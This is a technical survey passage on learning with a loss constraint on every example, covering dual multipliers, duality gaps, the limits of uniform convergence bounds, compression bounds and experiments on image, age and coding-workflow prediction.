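In this problem the multiplier is infinite at x = 0. The ratio is easier to see in a variant where the input is exactly 0 with probability p, which gives a finite multiplier of 2/p there. If p is 1%, the multiplier is 200, and a sample of 1,000 almost always includes a zero. If p is 0.01%, the multiplier is 20,000, and about nine in ten samples of that size contain no zero. An input with a large multiplier therefore matters a great deal to the solution but is likely to be missing from the training set.

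The main theorem of the paper turns this into a condition for learning. It concerns the **dual problem**, which starts from a fixed set of multipliers and finds the model with the lowest sum of objective and weighted constraint terms. This sum can't exceed P\*, because the constraint terms add nothing positive for a valid model. Each set of multipliers therefore gives a lower bound on P\*, and the dual problem looks for the multipliers that give the highest one. Call the result D\* for the full distribution and D̂\* for the sample. If no optimal multiplier exceeds γ, then with probability at least 1 − 3δ

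|D\* − D̂\*| ≤ 2ζ₀ + γζ

where ζ is the uniform convergence error of the constraint loss. The proof works as follows:

1. Take the optimal multipliers for the full distribution and read off their values at the training inputs. These weights depend on the problem and not on which sample was drawn.
2. Weights of at most γ increase the uniform convergence error of the constraint loss by at most a factor of γ. Together with the objective's error, this gives ζ₀ + γζ.
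3. Dual training picks the best multipliers for the sample, so D̂\* can't be lower than the value these particular weights give. This limits how far D̂\* can fall below D\*.
4. In the other direction, multipliers on the sampled points are nearly a special case of multipliers on the whole distribution, with all the weight packed tightly around those points. D̂\* can therefore exceed D\* by at most the objective's error.

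In a convex problem with a strongly convex objective, D\* equals P\*. The trained model then meets both parts of the PACC guarantee, because its objective is within 3ζ₀ + γζ of P\* and its violation probability is at most ζ_I.

The bound is loose, however. In the variant with p = 1%, γ is 200 and ζ is at least 0.04 for N = 1,000, so the bound is above 8 for an objective between 0 and 1. Yet training finds the exact answer in all but about one sample in 23,000. The theorem is more useful for identifying what makes a problem hard than for calculating a sample size.

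A developer also can't check γ in advance, since it depends on the unknown distribution. Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias (2026), in *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes*, make a related objection to the whole literature. Its theorems assume that some model satisfies the constraints with slack, and the required sample size depends on how much. The guarantees therefore depend on the distribution, even when the definitions require one sample size that works for every distribution. A bound that contains γ depends on the distribution too.

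### Capping the multipliers

If large multipliers are the problem, developers can simply forbid them. After each update, training cuts any multiplier above γ back to γ. Boero and colleagues prove that this capped dual problem is the dual of a relaxed version of the original:

minimize average objective + γ · average of |u(x)| subject to loss(x) ≤ c + u(x)

The new variable u(x), called slack, is the amount by which the model may exceed the limit on input x, and γ is the penalty per unit of slack. Each unit adds γ to the Lagrangian's term for that input and subtracts λ(x). If λ(x) is below γ, the best slack is zero. If λ(x) is above γ, adding slack lowers the Lagrangian without bound, so the dual value is minus infinity. Because the dual problem maximizes this value, only multipliers up to γ remain.

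The relaxation tends to be sparse, meaning that most inputs get no slack. Each unit of slack adds the same amount to the penalty on every input, so slack collects on the few inputs where meeting the constraint would worsen the objective most. A squared penalty would spread slack widely, because a small amount on any input would add almost nothing to the penalty.

With capped multipliers, the error bound 2ζ₀ + γζ holds without any assumption about the original multipliers. But it now measures the distance to the optimum of the relaxed problem, which permits violations. In the one-parameter problem, the relaxed optimum satisfies

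F(θ) = 2(1 − θ)/γ

The left side is the violation probability, and it does not depend on N. For γ = 100, the uniform distribution gives θ ≈ 0.020 and a violation probability of about 2.0%. The other distribution gives θ ≈ 0.195 and about 1.6%, so roughly 16 inputs in a training sample of 1,000 would violate the constraint. The constraint no longer holds on every training input, and adding more data will not change that.

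Both numbers for the second distribution are worse than the uncapped limits of 0.147 and 0.3%, but the cap provides stability. With 1,000 samples, capped training typically comes within about 0.01 of the relaxed optimum, while uncapped training is still far from its own target of zero. Raising γ reduces the violations but makes the error bound larger. With 1,000 samples, a cap above 2,000 has no effect, because the largest multiplier that training would produce is below that.

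Capping the multipliers is more attractive when some of them are large because of noise. Boero and colleagues fit a polynomial to noisy samples from a sine wave. The curve had to pass within a fixed distance of every sample and otherwise vary as little as possible. Capping the multipliers at 1.3 let the curve miss a small fraction of the samples, which made it smoother and closer to the sine wave. In the one-parameter problem, however, the constraint with the largest multiplier is the true requirement. Developers can't tell from the size of a multiplier which of these situations they are in.

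### What changes for neural networks

A neural network's output is not a convex function of its parameters, so D\* can be lower than P\*. The difference is the **duality gap**. Suppose there are only two models. Model A has an objective of 0 and exceeds the limit by 1. Model B has an objective of 1 and is under the limit by 1. With multiplier λ, the weighted sums are λ for A and 1 − λ for B. The lower of the two is highest at λ = 0.5, where both equal 0.5, so D\* is 0.5. Only B meets the limit, so P\* is 1 and the duality gap is 0.5.

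An equal blend of A and B would close the gap if its objective and loss were the averages of theirs, since it would meet the limit exactly with an objective of 0.5. Boero and colleagues therefore assume that the class of networks nearly equals its convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of its members. For every such average, some single network must give outputs within ν of it on almost every input and within ν₀ on average. The duality gap is then at most

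M (ν · average multiplier + ν₀)

where M limits how fast the losses change with the output. The multipliers here belong to a slightly stricter version of the problem.

The assumption is plausible for wide networks. Boero, Nixon and Ribeiro (2026) point out in *Learning Samples Importance* that a wider network can contain several smaller ones and combine their outputs in its last layer. But the combined network is larger than its parts, so a class of fixed width may not contain it. Enlarging the class reduces ν and generally increases the uniform convergence errors. Chamon and colleagues describe a trade-off between the amount of data, the richness of the class and the strictness of the constraints. They recommend simpler models and looser constraints when there is little data.

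If a developer could solve the constrained training problem exactly, the duality gap would affect only the objective. The violation probability would still be at most ζ_I, and the error in the objective would be at most the duality gap plus 3ζ₀ + γζ. More data does not remove the gap, which is why the result is called *near*-PACC.

In practice, developers train networks with multipliers, a way of solving the dual problem. At λ = 0.5, models A and B have the same weighted sum, so dual training may return A, which breaks the constraint. Boero and colleagues therefore claim only that at least one minimizer of the weighted sum has the near-PACC guarantee. The objective error in that guarantee also includes a slackness term, which is each example's multiplier times the room left under the limit, averaged over the training examples. For model B this term is 0.5. Developers can compute it after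 training, but no theorem gives its size in advance.

Even this limited claim is doubtful when there are several constraints. Rahimi and colleagues, who study average constraints, show that without convexity the dual solution determines only a weighted average of the constraint values of several minimizers. For example, one model may be over the limit by 1 on the first training example and under it by 1 on the second, while another model does the reverse. The average of their constraint values meets both limits, but neither model does. If the only model that meets both limits has a much higher objective, it need not be among the minimizers. The proof by Boero and colleagues rules out this cancellation by replacing the value of every satisfied constraint with zero, but does not justify that step.

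There are several partial remedies:

- Rahimi and colleagues show that a single model is enough if the dual function has no kink at its maximum. In the example with A and B, the lower bound has a kink at λ = 0.5.
- Boero, Hounie and Ribeiro (2025), in *AL-CoLe*, add a further penalty on violations. Under their assumptions, the solution of the constrained training problem is then itself a minimizer, though the result covers only average constraints.
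- Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro (2024), in *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems*, bound how far the best models found by dual training violate the constraints. The bound depends on the capacity of the model and the curvature of the objective.

For pointwise constraints, *Learning Samples Importance* gives a theorem that applies to whichever minimizer training returns. It assumes capped multipliers, a strongly convex objective, a nearly convex class and a model that satisfies the constraint with a margin. The theorem bounds the average size of violations, counting satisfied constraints as zero, so large violations can still occur on rare inputs. The bound contains a square root, so an error of 0.01 under the root adds about 0.1 to the bound.

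Dual training can work well without such a guarantee. When Boero and colleagues used it to train a network to predict which coding workflows succeed, it reduced the largest test losses. All of these theorems also require the uniform convergence errors ζ₀ and ζ to be small for the class of networks in use, and the theorems that bound how often violations occur require ζ_I to be small too.

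## Neural networks that fit every training example and the failure of uniform convergence bounds

Large neural networks can fit almost any labels, so their uniform convergence errors are usually large. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced the labels of training images with random ones. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, standard networks still fit essentially every label, with no new settings and only a little more training time. On ImageNet, a network fit 95.2% of about a million random labels drawn from 1,000 categories.

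Suppose the pointwise constraint is that the network gives each image its assigned label. Three of the CIFAR-10 runs, all without regularization (measures that discourage overfitting), satisfied it on the whole training set:

| Network | Training labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (convolutional) | True | 100% | 85.75% |
| Perceptron with three hidden layers | True | 100% | 52.39% |
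| Inception (convolutional) | Random | 100% | 9.78% |

In the three runs, the probability of a violation on new inputs is about 14%, 48% and 90%, and guessing would also give 90%. Training-set satisfaction is the same in all three, so we can't use it to tell whether a model generalizes.

The experiment also rules out a proof of generalization that covers every network of a given architecture. Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can fit any labels on n examples with d features. A large enough network can therefore fit the training images with their true labels and an equal number of other images with wrong labels, so it passes the training set but fails on the other images. As *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains, if training effectively chose from a simple class, random labels would have led to a high training error.

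However, training on real data may never produce the bad networks, so a proof might need to cover only the networks that training does produce. Many later bounds take this approach, using the size of the weights or their distance from their starting values. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) computed two such bounds for a five-layer network that was trained on handwritten digits one example at a time. With ten times as much data, the test error fell by a factor of about 2.7, but the bounds grew by a factor of almost 5. When the network was trained on batches of 32 examples, the bounds shrank with more data, but more slowly than the error.

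### The tightest uniform bound

Nagarajan and Kolter then asked whether a better choice of class could ever solve the problem. They defined the smallest class that could still support a proof:

1. Choose a collection of training sets that has a total probability of at least 1 − δ.
2. Let H contain only the models that the training algorithm produces from the sets in this collection.
3. Find the largest value of |true error of h − error of h on S|, over every h in H and every S in the collection.

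In step 3, the set S can differ from the one that produced h. The **tightest algorithm-dependent uniform convergence bound** is the lowest value that any choice of collection can give. If this bound is close to 1, so is every other two-sided uniform convergence bound for the algorithm.

### A linear classifier with a misclassified copy of its training set

The simplest example is a linear classifier trained on m examples with labels y = +1 or −1. Each input has a signal part x₁ = 2yu, where u is a fixed vector with squared length 1/m, and a noise part x₂, which contains no information about the label. The D coordinates of x₂ are independent Gaussians with variance 32/D, so its squared length is close to 32.

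The classifier predicts the sign of w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂. One pass of gradient descent from zero adds up the training inputs, each multiplied by its label, which gives w₁ = 2mu and w₂ = Σ yᵢx₂ᵢ. Multiply the output by the correct label, so that a positive number means a correct answer. The signal then contributes 4m|u|² = 4 for every input, while the contribution of the noise varies:

| Input | Signal | Noise | Total |
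|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 4 | about 32 | about 36 |
| New input | 4 | about 0 | about 4 |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | about −32 | about −28 |

The noise of each training example is one of the terms in w₂, so it overlaps with w₂, whereas the noise of a new input is nearly perpendicular to it. If D is 1,000 times m, the totals have a standard deviation of about 1, and the classifier gets roughly one new input in 26,000 wrong. But if x₂ is replaced by −x₂ in every training example, the same classifier gets all of them wrong.

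The bound fails because this copy is an ordinary dataset:

1. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the reversed copy S′ has the same distribution as the training set S.
2. Whatever collection the proof uses, S falls outside it with probability at most δ, and so does S′.
3. The classifier has an unusually high test error with probability at most δ, and gets any of S′ right with probability at most 2δ/3.
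4. These probabilities add up to less than 4δ. For δ ≤ 1/4, there must therefore be a training set S for which none of these things happens.
5. The classifier trained on that S has a true error of at most some tiny ε and an error of 1 on S′, which is also in the collection. The bound is therefore at least 1 − ε.

Each classifier does badly on some dataset that is extremely unlikely to be drawn as its test set. A uniform convergence proof can't discard all of these bad datasets, because each classifier has a different one and the proof can discard only a single set of datasets, with total probability δ, for all classifiers.

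Uniform convergence held in the one-parameter problem but was not enough, while here it fails even though the constraint carries over almost perfectly. The actual violation probability is about 0.004%, but the error ζ_I, which bounds that probability in the theorems for pointwise constraints, is nearly 1 even for the smallest possible class. Failing to prove generalization is therefore not evidence that generalization fails, but it isn't reassuring either, because the program that memorizes harmful prompts also gets a useless bound.

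### The two-sphere experiment

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a neural network trained in the usual way. The inputs were points in 1,000 dimensions, spread evenly over two spheres with the same center and radii of 1 and 1.1, and the network had to tell which sphere each point was on. It had two layers and 100,000 hidden units, and training continued until it classified 99% of the training examples correctly by a wide margin. As the number of training examples increased from about 4,000 to 65,000, the test error fell roughly in proportion to one over the square root of that number.

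Moving every training point straight across to the other sphere and switching its label produces the bad dataset. This dataset has the same distribution as the original, yet the network misclassified every point in it, even when there were about 60,000. The learned boundary bends around each training point far enough to enclose its counterpart on the other sphere, only 0.1 away. In 1,000 dimensions, two independent points on the unit sphere are typically about 1.4 apart, so a random test point almost never lands in one of these bends.

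Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that large networks generally learn a boundary that is simple overall but has many tiny irregularities near the training data. These irregularities hardly affect the probability of a violation, but they rule out a guarantee that every input within 0.1 of a training point satisfies the constraint. Someone who knows the training data can easily find the violations.

### Replies to the negative result

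Bartlett and Long (2020), in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*, point out that the construction breaks the bound in the harmless direction, since the classifier's true error is much lower than its error on S′. A performance guarantee only has to rule out the opposite case, in which a bad model does well on its training data. Every typical classifier in the linear example has a true error of at most ε, so its true error can't exceed its error on any training set by more than ε.

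That one-sided bound is easy to state only because the classifiers are already known to be accurate. Nagarajan and Kolter had anticipated the objection, and replied that existing techniques in effect bound the gap between training and test error in both directions and are hard to make one-sided. These techniques include PAC-Bayes bounds, which cover randomized models and become looser the further training moves from a distribution fixed in advance. Their result is best read as a limit on these proof techniques.

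Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, keep the two-sided bound but apply it to a different model. They compare the trained model h with a **surrogate** Q, a similar model that depends less on the details of the training data:

true error of h − training error of h = [true error of h − true error of Q] + [true error of Q − training error of Q] + [training error of Q − training error of h]

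Uniform convergence only has to control the middle bracket. In one of their examples, the inputs are strings of random bits, and the label depends on whether ones are in the majority. The classifier is wrong only on strings made by flipping every bit of a training string. It therefore misclassifies a flipped copy of its training set, so the usual bound fails. The surrogate averages over classifiers trained after randomly redrawing the first k bits of each training string, which cuts the error on the flipped copy to about 2^(−k). For 1,000 strings of 100 bits and k = 30, their theorem limits the original classifier's expected error to about 0.001%.

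In this example, a direct calculation gives an even smaller bound without a surrogate. For a real network, someone would have to work out which details of the training data are safe to discard and show that the network and its surrogate have similar true errors.

### Uniform convergence over models that fit every example

A third reply, *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro, 2020), is closer to constrained training because it requires uniform convergence only over models with zero training error. The bound for consistent hypotheses in a finite class has the same restriction.

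"On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning" studies linear regression with a few useful features, a huge number of junk features, and labels that contain random noise of variance σ². No predictor can have a mean squared error below σ² on new data. The minimum-norm interpolator, the smallest set of weights that fits every training label exactly, approaches that error as the data grow. Ordinary uniform convergence can't show this. It bounds the largest gap, in either direction, between training error and error on new data across a set of predictors. Because the interpolator's training error is zero, the bound would have to approach σ². But the largest gap grows without limit across all predictors with weights no larger than the interpolator's, and it is still at least 3σ² across only the predictors that the algorithm typically produces.

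Restricting the class to predictors that fit every example changes the result. Among those with a norm of at most α times the minimum, the worst true error approaches exactly α²σ². A predictor in this class whose norm is 10% above the minimum therefore has a true error of at most 1.21σ² in the limit, which neither a small norm nor a perfect fit guarantees on its own.

Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, extend this to Gaussian inputs in general. If B limits the norm of the weights, every interpolator within that limit satisfies, with high probability,

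true error ≤ (1 + γ) B² · (mean squared length of an input) / n

where n is the number of examples and γ shrinks as n grows. The proof depends on Gaussian inputs, although Koehler and colleagues know of no reason why a similar bound should not hold more widely.

These results are about average error, and a constraint on each individual example can still fail often on new inputs. Suppose the squared error must stay below the noise variance σ² on every example. An interpolator satisfies this on the training set because its error there is zero. On new examples, even the best possible predictor breaks the limit whenever the noise exceeds one standard deviation, which happens about 32% of the time if the noise is Gaussian. The constraint therefore does not carry over, even though statisticians call this kind of overfitting benign because the average error is as low as it can be.

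### What no bound based on the training data can do

Bartlett and Long also prove a negative result about bounds that use only the learned model, the number of examples n and the confidence level, and that hold for a broad set of distributions. If such a bound meets a mild condition on how it changes with more data, it must sometimes exceed a fixed constant even though the model's error is within about 1/√n of the best possible.

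The proof compares two situations. In one, all inputs come from a finite list only a few times as long as the training set, so training inputs often recur and the noise memorized with them causes errors. In the other, inputs never repeat and the memorized noise does no harm. The minimum-norm interpolator looks the same in both, so a bound valid in the first must be loose in the second. Koehler and colleagues reply that their own bound also uses the fact that the training error is zero.

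Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, also allow a bound to use the training set. The paper responds to *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, in which Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) trained over 10,000 networks to test more than 40 proposed measures of generalization and found surprising failures. Gastpar and colleagues prove that some failures are unavoidable. If the VC dimension is at least twice the number of training examples, no formula based on the class, the training set and the learned model can always estimate the true error to within about 1/8, and every such formula fails for at least 49% of combinations of algorithm and distribution.

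Taking the training algorithm into account helps only partly. An algorithm that learns certain rich classes well can't also have an error estimate that is tight for every distribution. A tight bound therefore requires assumptions about the data, the algorithm or both. A bound can still be tight for one particular network and dataset.

Algorithmic stability measures how much the trained model changes when one training example changes, so bounds based on it don't have to cover every model in a class. Zhang and colleagues note that its standard form ignores the labels, so it can't distinguish training on true labels from training on random ones. *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026) adds that classical stability bounds are often vacuous for large models that fit all their training data.

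Gastpar and colleagues point out that a validation set can always bound the error, but they see this as a measurement that explains little about why a model generalizes. The measurement is enough for a developer who only needs to know how often a constraint fails.

### Compression bounds for language models

Bounds based on compression have made more progress with large models. They use Langford's weighted bound and give a model a weight of 2^(−b) if a code fixed before training can describe it in b bits. The term ln(1/P(f)) then becomes b ln 2, so the bound is small if b is small relative to the number of examples, however many parameters the model has.

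For pretrained language models with billions of parameters, such bounds are no longer vacuous. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi et al., 2026) gives the tightest so far. A student model generates candidate batches of training text from a known random seed. A teacher model, trained on real data, selects one so that the selected batch follows the teacher's own distribution. The student trains on that batch, and the code records only which candidate the teacher selected. Anyone with this record can repeat the process and rebuild the student without the teacher.

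Each selection takes few bits when student and teacher nearly agree. The total is about one bit per parameter for models whose size and amount of training data make the best use of the available computing power. The previous best bounds relied on rounding each parameter to four bits. The new bound also gets tighter as models grow. It limits the average loss of the student, an approximate copy of the teacher, on text like the training text, but it does not limit how often the student breaks a constraint on individual prompts.

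A code with one bit per parameter would still be far too long for a billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 1,000 prompts. But if the starting model does not depend on those prompts, the code only has to describe what fine-tuning changed. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) applies this idea to models trained on automatically scored answers.

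The change has to be very simple for Langford's formula to give a low limit on the violation probability. With no violations on 1,000 training prompts, the limit is 10%, at 95% confidence, only if the whole change can be described in at most about 140 bits. For a 1% limit, the maximum is about 10 bits with 1,000 prompts and about 1,400 bits with 100,000.

Developers can also optimize the instructions given to a model instead of its weights. If all instructions of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 get equal prior probability, each takes about 330 bits to specify, and the bound for 1,000 examples is about 23%. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) uses a more informative prior to get useful bounds from small datasets. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) concerns language models that grade answers.

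### Enforcing constraints on a validation set

Developers can also avoid the problem by fitting the model on one dataset and enforcing the constraints on another. Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018) do this in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*. They constrain averages, for example by limiting how much the rate of positive decisions may differ between groups.

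Training alternates between two steps. The first step holds the multipliers fixed and finds the model with the lowest weighted sum of objective and constraint terms on the training set. The second measures the constraints on the validation set and raises the multipliers of those the model violates. The validation data therefore affect the model only through a few multipliers.

In the version that Cotter and colleagues analyze without assuming convexity, the multipliers can take only a finite number of values. Each setting leads to one model, which depends only on the training set. The validation set is then used to assess a short list of candidates, so the size of the network does not enter the bound on constraint violations, though it still affects the bound on the objective. The guarantee applies to a random mixture of the candidates and assumes that each training step finds a near-optimal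 solution, which can't be guaranteed for neural networks. In experiments, simplified versions without these guarantees still satisfied the constraints better on new data.

The same idea works for a pointwise constraint if the developer treats the share of inputs that violate it as the average to control. Suppose a developer trains 100 refusal models with different settings and chooses one that has no violations on 1,000 fresh validation prompts. By the bound for finite classes, the chosen model's violation probability is at most 0.76% with 95% confidence. The limit would be 0.30% if the developer had picked a single model before testing it on those prompts and it had no violations.

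However, the list of candidates has to stay short. If the developer also used the validation set to choose between two values for the multiplier of each of 1,000 training prompts, there would be 2^1000 candidates and the bound would rise to about 70%. The developer can avoid this by setting the individual multipliers with the training set and using the validation set only to choose a few overall settings, such as the loss limit or the cap on the multipliers.

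## Classifiers and regressors trained with a loss limit on every example

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 limited the loss on every training example in ordinary classification and regression tasks. This often reduces the largest losses on test data, but the limit itself does not carry over to test data.

### One multiplier per example

Ramirez, Hounie and colleagues (2025), in *Feasible Learning*, drop the objective altogether. They accept any model that satisfies loss(xᵢ) ≤ c on every training example and do not prefer one such model to another. Training starts with all multipliers at zero and repeats three steps:

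1. Draw a small batch of examples and compute the loss on each.
2. Raise the multiplier of each example in the batch if its loss exceeds the limit, and lower it otherwise: λᵢ ← max(0, λᵢ + η (loss(xᵢ) − c)), where η is a small step size.
3. Take an ordinary gradient step on the batch's losses, each weighted by its multiplier.

The multiplier update has to come before the gradient step because a gradient step with all weights at zero would change nothing. Compared with ERM, the method only has to store and update one extra number per example, which is negligible for a large network. *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (2026) calls this kind of scheme standard in constrained deep learning, and Hounie and colleagues use a version of it to fine-tune language models.

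A multiplier reflects how hard an example has been to fit so far, as well as its current loss. One of the experiments below uses c = 0.51 and η = 0.0001. With these values, an image with a loss of 2.51 on each of ten passes through the data has a multiplier of 0.002 afterward. If its loss then drops to 0.01, each further pass subtracts only 0.00005, so the image keeps influencing training for another 40 passes. Losses can therefore fall far below the limit, although the method does not explicitly require this.

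Without an objective, the multipliers also can't determine which acceptable model training will find. If some model meets every limit, setting all multipliers to zero solves the dual problem, and every model then minimizes the weighted sum, so the outcome depends on the path training takes. Ramirez and colleagues illustrate this by fitting polynomials to 20 noisy points from a cosine wave. ERM overfits when the polynomial has a high degree, while their method finds a smoother curve, even though the overfitted curve also satisfies every limit.

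### Relaxing limits that no model can meet

If no model can meet a particular limit, its multiplier grows forever and can destabilize training. The resilient version of the method adds slack uᵢ to each limit, at a quadratic price:

minimize (α/2) Σ uᵢ² subject to loss(xᵢ) ≤ c + uᵢ

For a given multiplier, the best amount of slack is λᵢ/α. Substituting this changes the update to

λᵢ ← max(0, λᵢ + η (loss(xᵢ) − c − λᵢ/α))

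The new term shrinks the multiplier slightly on every pass. If an example's loss stays at some value above c, its multiplier settles at α(loss − c). *Everywhere Learning*, by Boero and colleagues, instead uses a linear penalty on slack, which caps every multiplier at the same fixed value.

If a model can meet all the limits, the best slack is zero and the relaxed problem has the same solutions as the original. α does not affect which models are optimal, because the problem minimizes only slack, but it does affect training. With η = 0.0001, the extra term removes 0.01% of a multiplier per pass when α = 1 and 10% when α = 0.001, so past violations quickly lose their influence on training when α is small.

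Ordinary gradient descent can also solve the relaxed problem without multipliers, because substituting the best multiplier for each example leaves (α/2) Σ max(0, loss(xᵢ) − c)² to minimize.

### Image classification on CIFAR-10

Ramirez and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. The loss was the cross-entropy −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct category, so a limit of 0.51 requires p to be at least 0.6. The results below are averages over several runs.

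| Method | Limit | Mean training loss | Training accuracy | Mean test loss | Largest test loss | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | none | 0.002 | 100.0% | 0.30 | 12.8 | 93.2% |
| Feasible Learning | 0.51 | 0.015 | 99.7% | 0.34 | 14.9 | 91.8% |
| Resilient, α = 0.001 | 0.51 | 0.479 | 99.9% | 0.65 | 5.3 | 92.5% |
| Resilient, α = 0.001 | 0 | 0.078 | 100.0% | 0.31 | 7.2 | 92.8% |
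| Squared excess, no multipliers | 0.51 | 0.337 | 97.8% | 0.52 | 8.8 | 88.1% |

Feasible Learning satisfied the limit on nearly all training images. Its training accuracy was 99.7%, so it misclassified about 150 images, all of which exceeded the limit. Its mean training loss was 0.015, so at most about 3% of the training images had a loss above 0.51.

The network broke the limit much more often on test images. It misclassified 8.2% of them, and every misclassified image breaks the limit because the correct category then has a probability of at most 0.5. The share of violations is probably higher than 8.2%, since the network can classify an image correctly while giving the right category a probability below 0.6.

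ERM satisfied the same limit on at least 99.6% of the training images without being required to. A network that can fit every image has losses near zero after standard training, so a limit of 0.51 rules out almost none of the solutions ERM would have chosen. Unsurprisingly, then, the constraint did not improve test accuracy.

It also did not reduce the size of the worst violations. The largest test loss, 14.9, means the model assigned the correct category a probability of about one in three million. Ramirez and colleagues say their method produced fewer very high losses than ERM on all their tasks, but their detailed results for CIFAR-10 slightly favor ERM on both training and test images.

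With a small α and a limit of 0.51, the resilient version reduced the largest test loss to 5.3, but the mean test loss more than doubled, to 0.65. This is above the limit, so even the average constraint, which held in training, failed on the test set. At least 7.5% of test images still violated the pointwise constraint.

A limit of zero gave a much better tradeoff, with the largest test loss falling from 12.8 to 7.2 while the mean rose only from 0.298 to 0.309. Ramirez and colleagues explain that with a small α more multipliers drop to zero, which reduces the pressure to overfit. Overfitting most of the data can make a network very confident in its wrong answers on unusual images. Test accuracy stayed within a percentage point of ERM's, so the network made about as many mistakes but was less confident in the worst ones.

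Two procedures for the same constrained problem can apparently produce quite different networks. Minimizing the squared excess directly has the same optimal solutions as the resilient version, but it reached only 88.1% test accuracy. Ramirez and colleagues suspect numerical problems, since squaring makes large gradients larger and small ones smaller.

### Estimating age from photographs

Regression is a harder test because the model has to keep a numerical error small instead of getting a category right. Ramirez and colleagues trained on 4,438 photographs from UTKFace, a collection of faces labeled with ages. They rescaled the ages to have a standard deviation of 1, so a squared error of 1 means the prediction is off by one standard deviation.

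One set of runs used a squared-error limit of zero, which no model can meet because the collection contains duplicate photographs labeled with different ages. If two labels for the same photograph differ by d, at least one of the squared errors must be d²/4 or more. A zero limit is also awkward for the basic algorithm because a squared error can't be negative, so the multipliers can never decrease.

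The basic method did worse than ERM here, with a mean squared error of 0.47 on test photographs compared with 0.42. The resilient version did better than both for the two smallest values of α, at 0.37 to 0.38, even though ERM is meant to minimize the average error.

The largest squared error on test photographs was between 10.8 and 12.4 for ERM, the basic method and all five values of α. Results varied by about 0.5 to 1.3 from run to run, so these differences are mostly noise. On the training set, the largest squared error was between 0.30 and 0.87, except for one setting where it averaged 2.58. In the worst test cases the predicted age was more than three standard deviations off, whereas the worst training errors were usually below one standard deviation.

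The runs with a limit of 0.02 are a fairer test because a model may be able to meet that limit. With α = 0.1, the resilient version had lower training losses than ERM across the whole range, from the easiest photographs to the hardest. On held-out photographs, the two loss distributions overlapped, and the mean squared error was 0.41, about 20 times the limit. The constraint improved the network's fit to difficult training photographs but did little to improve its fit to new difficult ones.

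Memorization may explain this. Some photographs ended training with a small error but one of the largest multipliers. They included one of an unusually old person, a blurred one and one of a repeated subject with conflicting labels. The network had memorized these photographs. Memorizing a blurred face doesn't help it with other blurred faces, and can do harm if the label is wrong.

### Predicting which coding workflows succeed

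Large weights are more useful when the hard examples have something in common. In *Everywhere Learning*, Boero and colleagues trained a network to predict whether a workflow, a team of language-model agents with set roles, would solve a given coding problem. The data came from FLORA-Bench, a benchmark for such predictions. Its coding problems came from two older collections, MBPP and HumanEval, and MBPP supplied far more of the training examples.

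Boero and colleagues trained models to minimize the average cross-entropy while holding the loss on each example below a limit, whereas Feasible Learning has no objective to minimize. They compared ERM with two constrained versions, one with multipliers capped at 1 and one without a cap, over ten runs each. The scarce HumanEval examples received larger multipliers, as expected if a multiplier is an example's sensitivity divided by its probability.

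The capped version changed the test results as follows, relative to ERM.

| Source | Change in loss | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (scarce) | −11.2% | +10.0% |
| MBPP (common) | +41.1% | −0.7% |

The loss on MBPP rose sharply with little effect on accuracy because many predictions stayed correct but became less confident. If the probability of the true label falls from 0.90 to 0.86, for example, the loss rises by about 43%, but the prediction is still correct. A developer who only needs a yes or no loses almost no accuracy on MBPP and gains a lot on HumanEval. The higher loss matters more to someone who uses the probabilities themselves, perhaps to decide which workflows are worth running.

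Without the cap, nearly all test losses stayed below 1.5. The highest losses were well below ERM's, though ERM had lower losses on the easy examples. This is the clearest case in which pointwise training shortened the tail on new data. But a loss of 1.5 means a probability of only 0.22 for the true label, so the network can still be 78% confident in the wrong answer. To guarantee correct predictions, the losses would have to stay below 0.69.

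### Extensions to digits and power grids

In *Learning Samples Importance*, Boero and colleagues repeated the workflow experiment on another part of FLORA-Bench, with a loss limit of 0.1, which requires a probability of at least 0.90 for the true label. This time the objective was to rank successful workflows above unsuccessful ones. Constrained training satisfied the limits better than both ERM and Feasible Learning, which has limits but no objective. An objective may therefore help a network meet its constraints, perhaps because it steers training toward some of the many models that fit.

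The constraints carried over to test data best on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The network's score for the correct digit had to exceed its score for each of the nine other digits by at least 1, which gave 540,000 constraints for 60,000 training images. Training minimized the size of the network's weights subject to these constraints. The constraints came close to holding across almost the entire test set.

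MNIST is an easy dataset, and only about 0.5% of its constraints were active, compared with 54% for the workflows. The MNIST result fits the pattern from convex problems, where a solution that depends on few constraints rarely violates new ones, but one dataset is weak evidence that networks behave the same way.

*Learning Samples Importance* mainly aims to replace the list of multipliers with a second network that predicts a multiplier from the input. This network can also assign multipliers to examples outside the training set. Given one active and one inactive constraint on unseen data, the network predicted a higher multiplier for the active one about 92% of the time for digits and 93% for workflows.

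Boero and colleagues also added new digits to the MNIST constraints and solved the problem again. Adding digits with higher predicted multipliers worsened the objective more. A developer could use these predictions to decide which new examples to add to the training set. The second network must be large enough to enforce each constraint separately. *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* cites earlier work in which multiplier networks that were too small in effect enforced only averages of the constraints.

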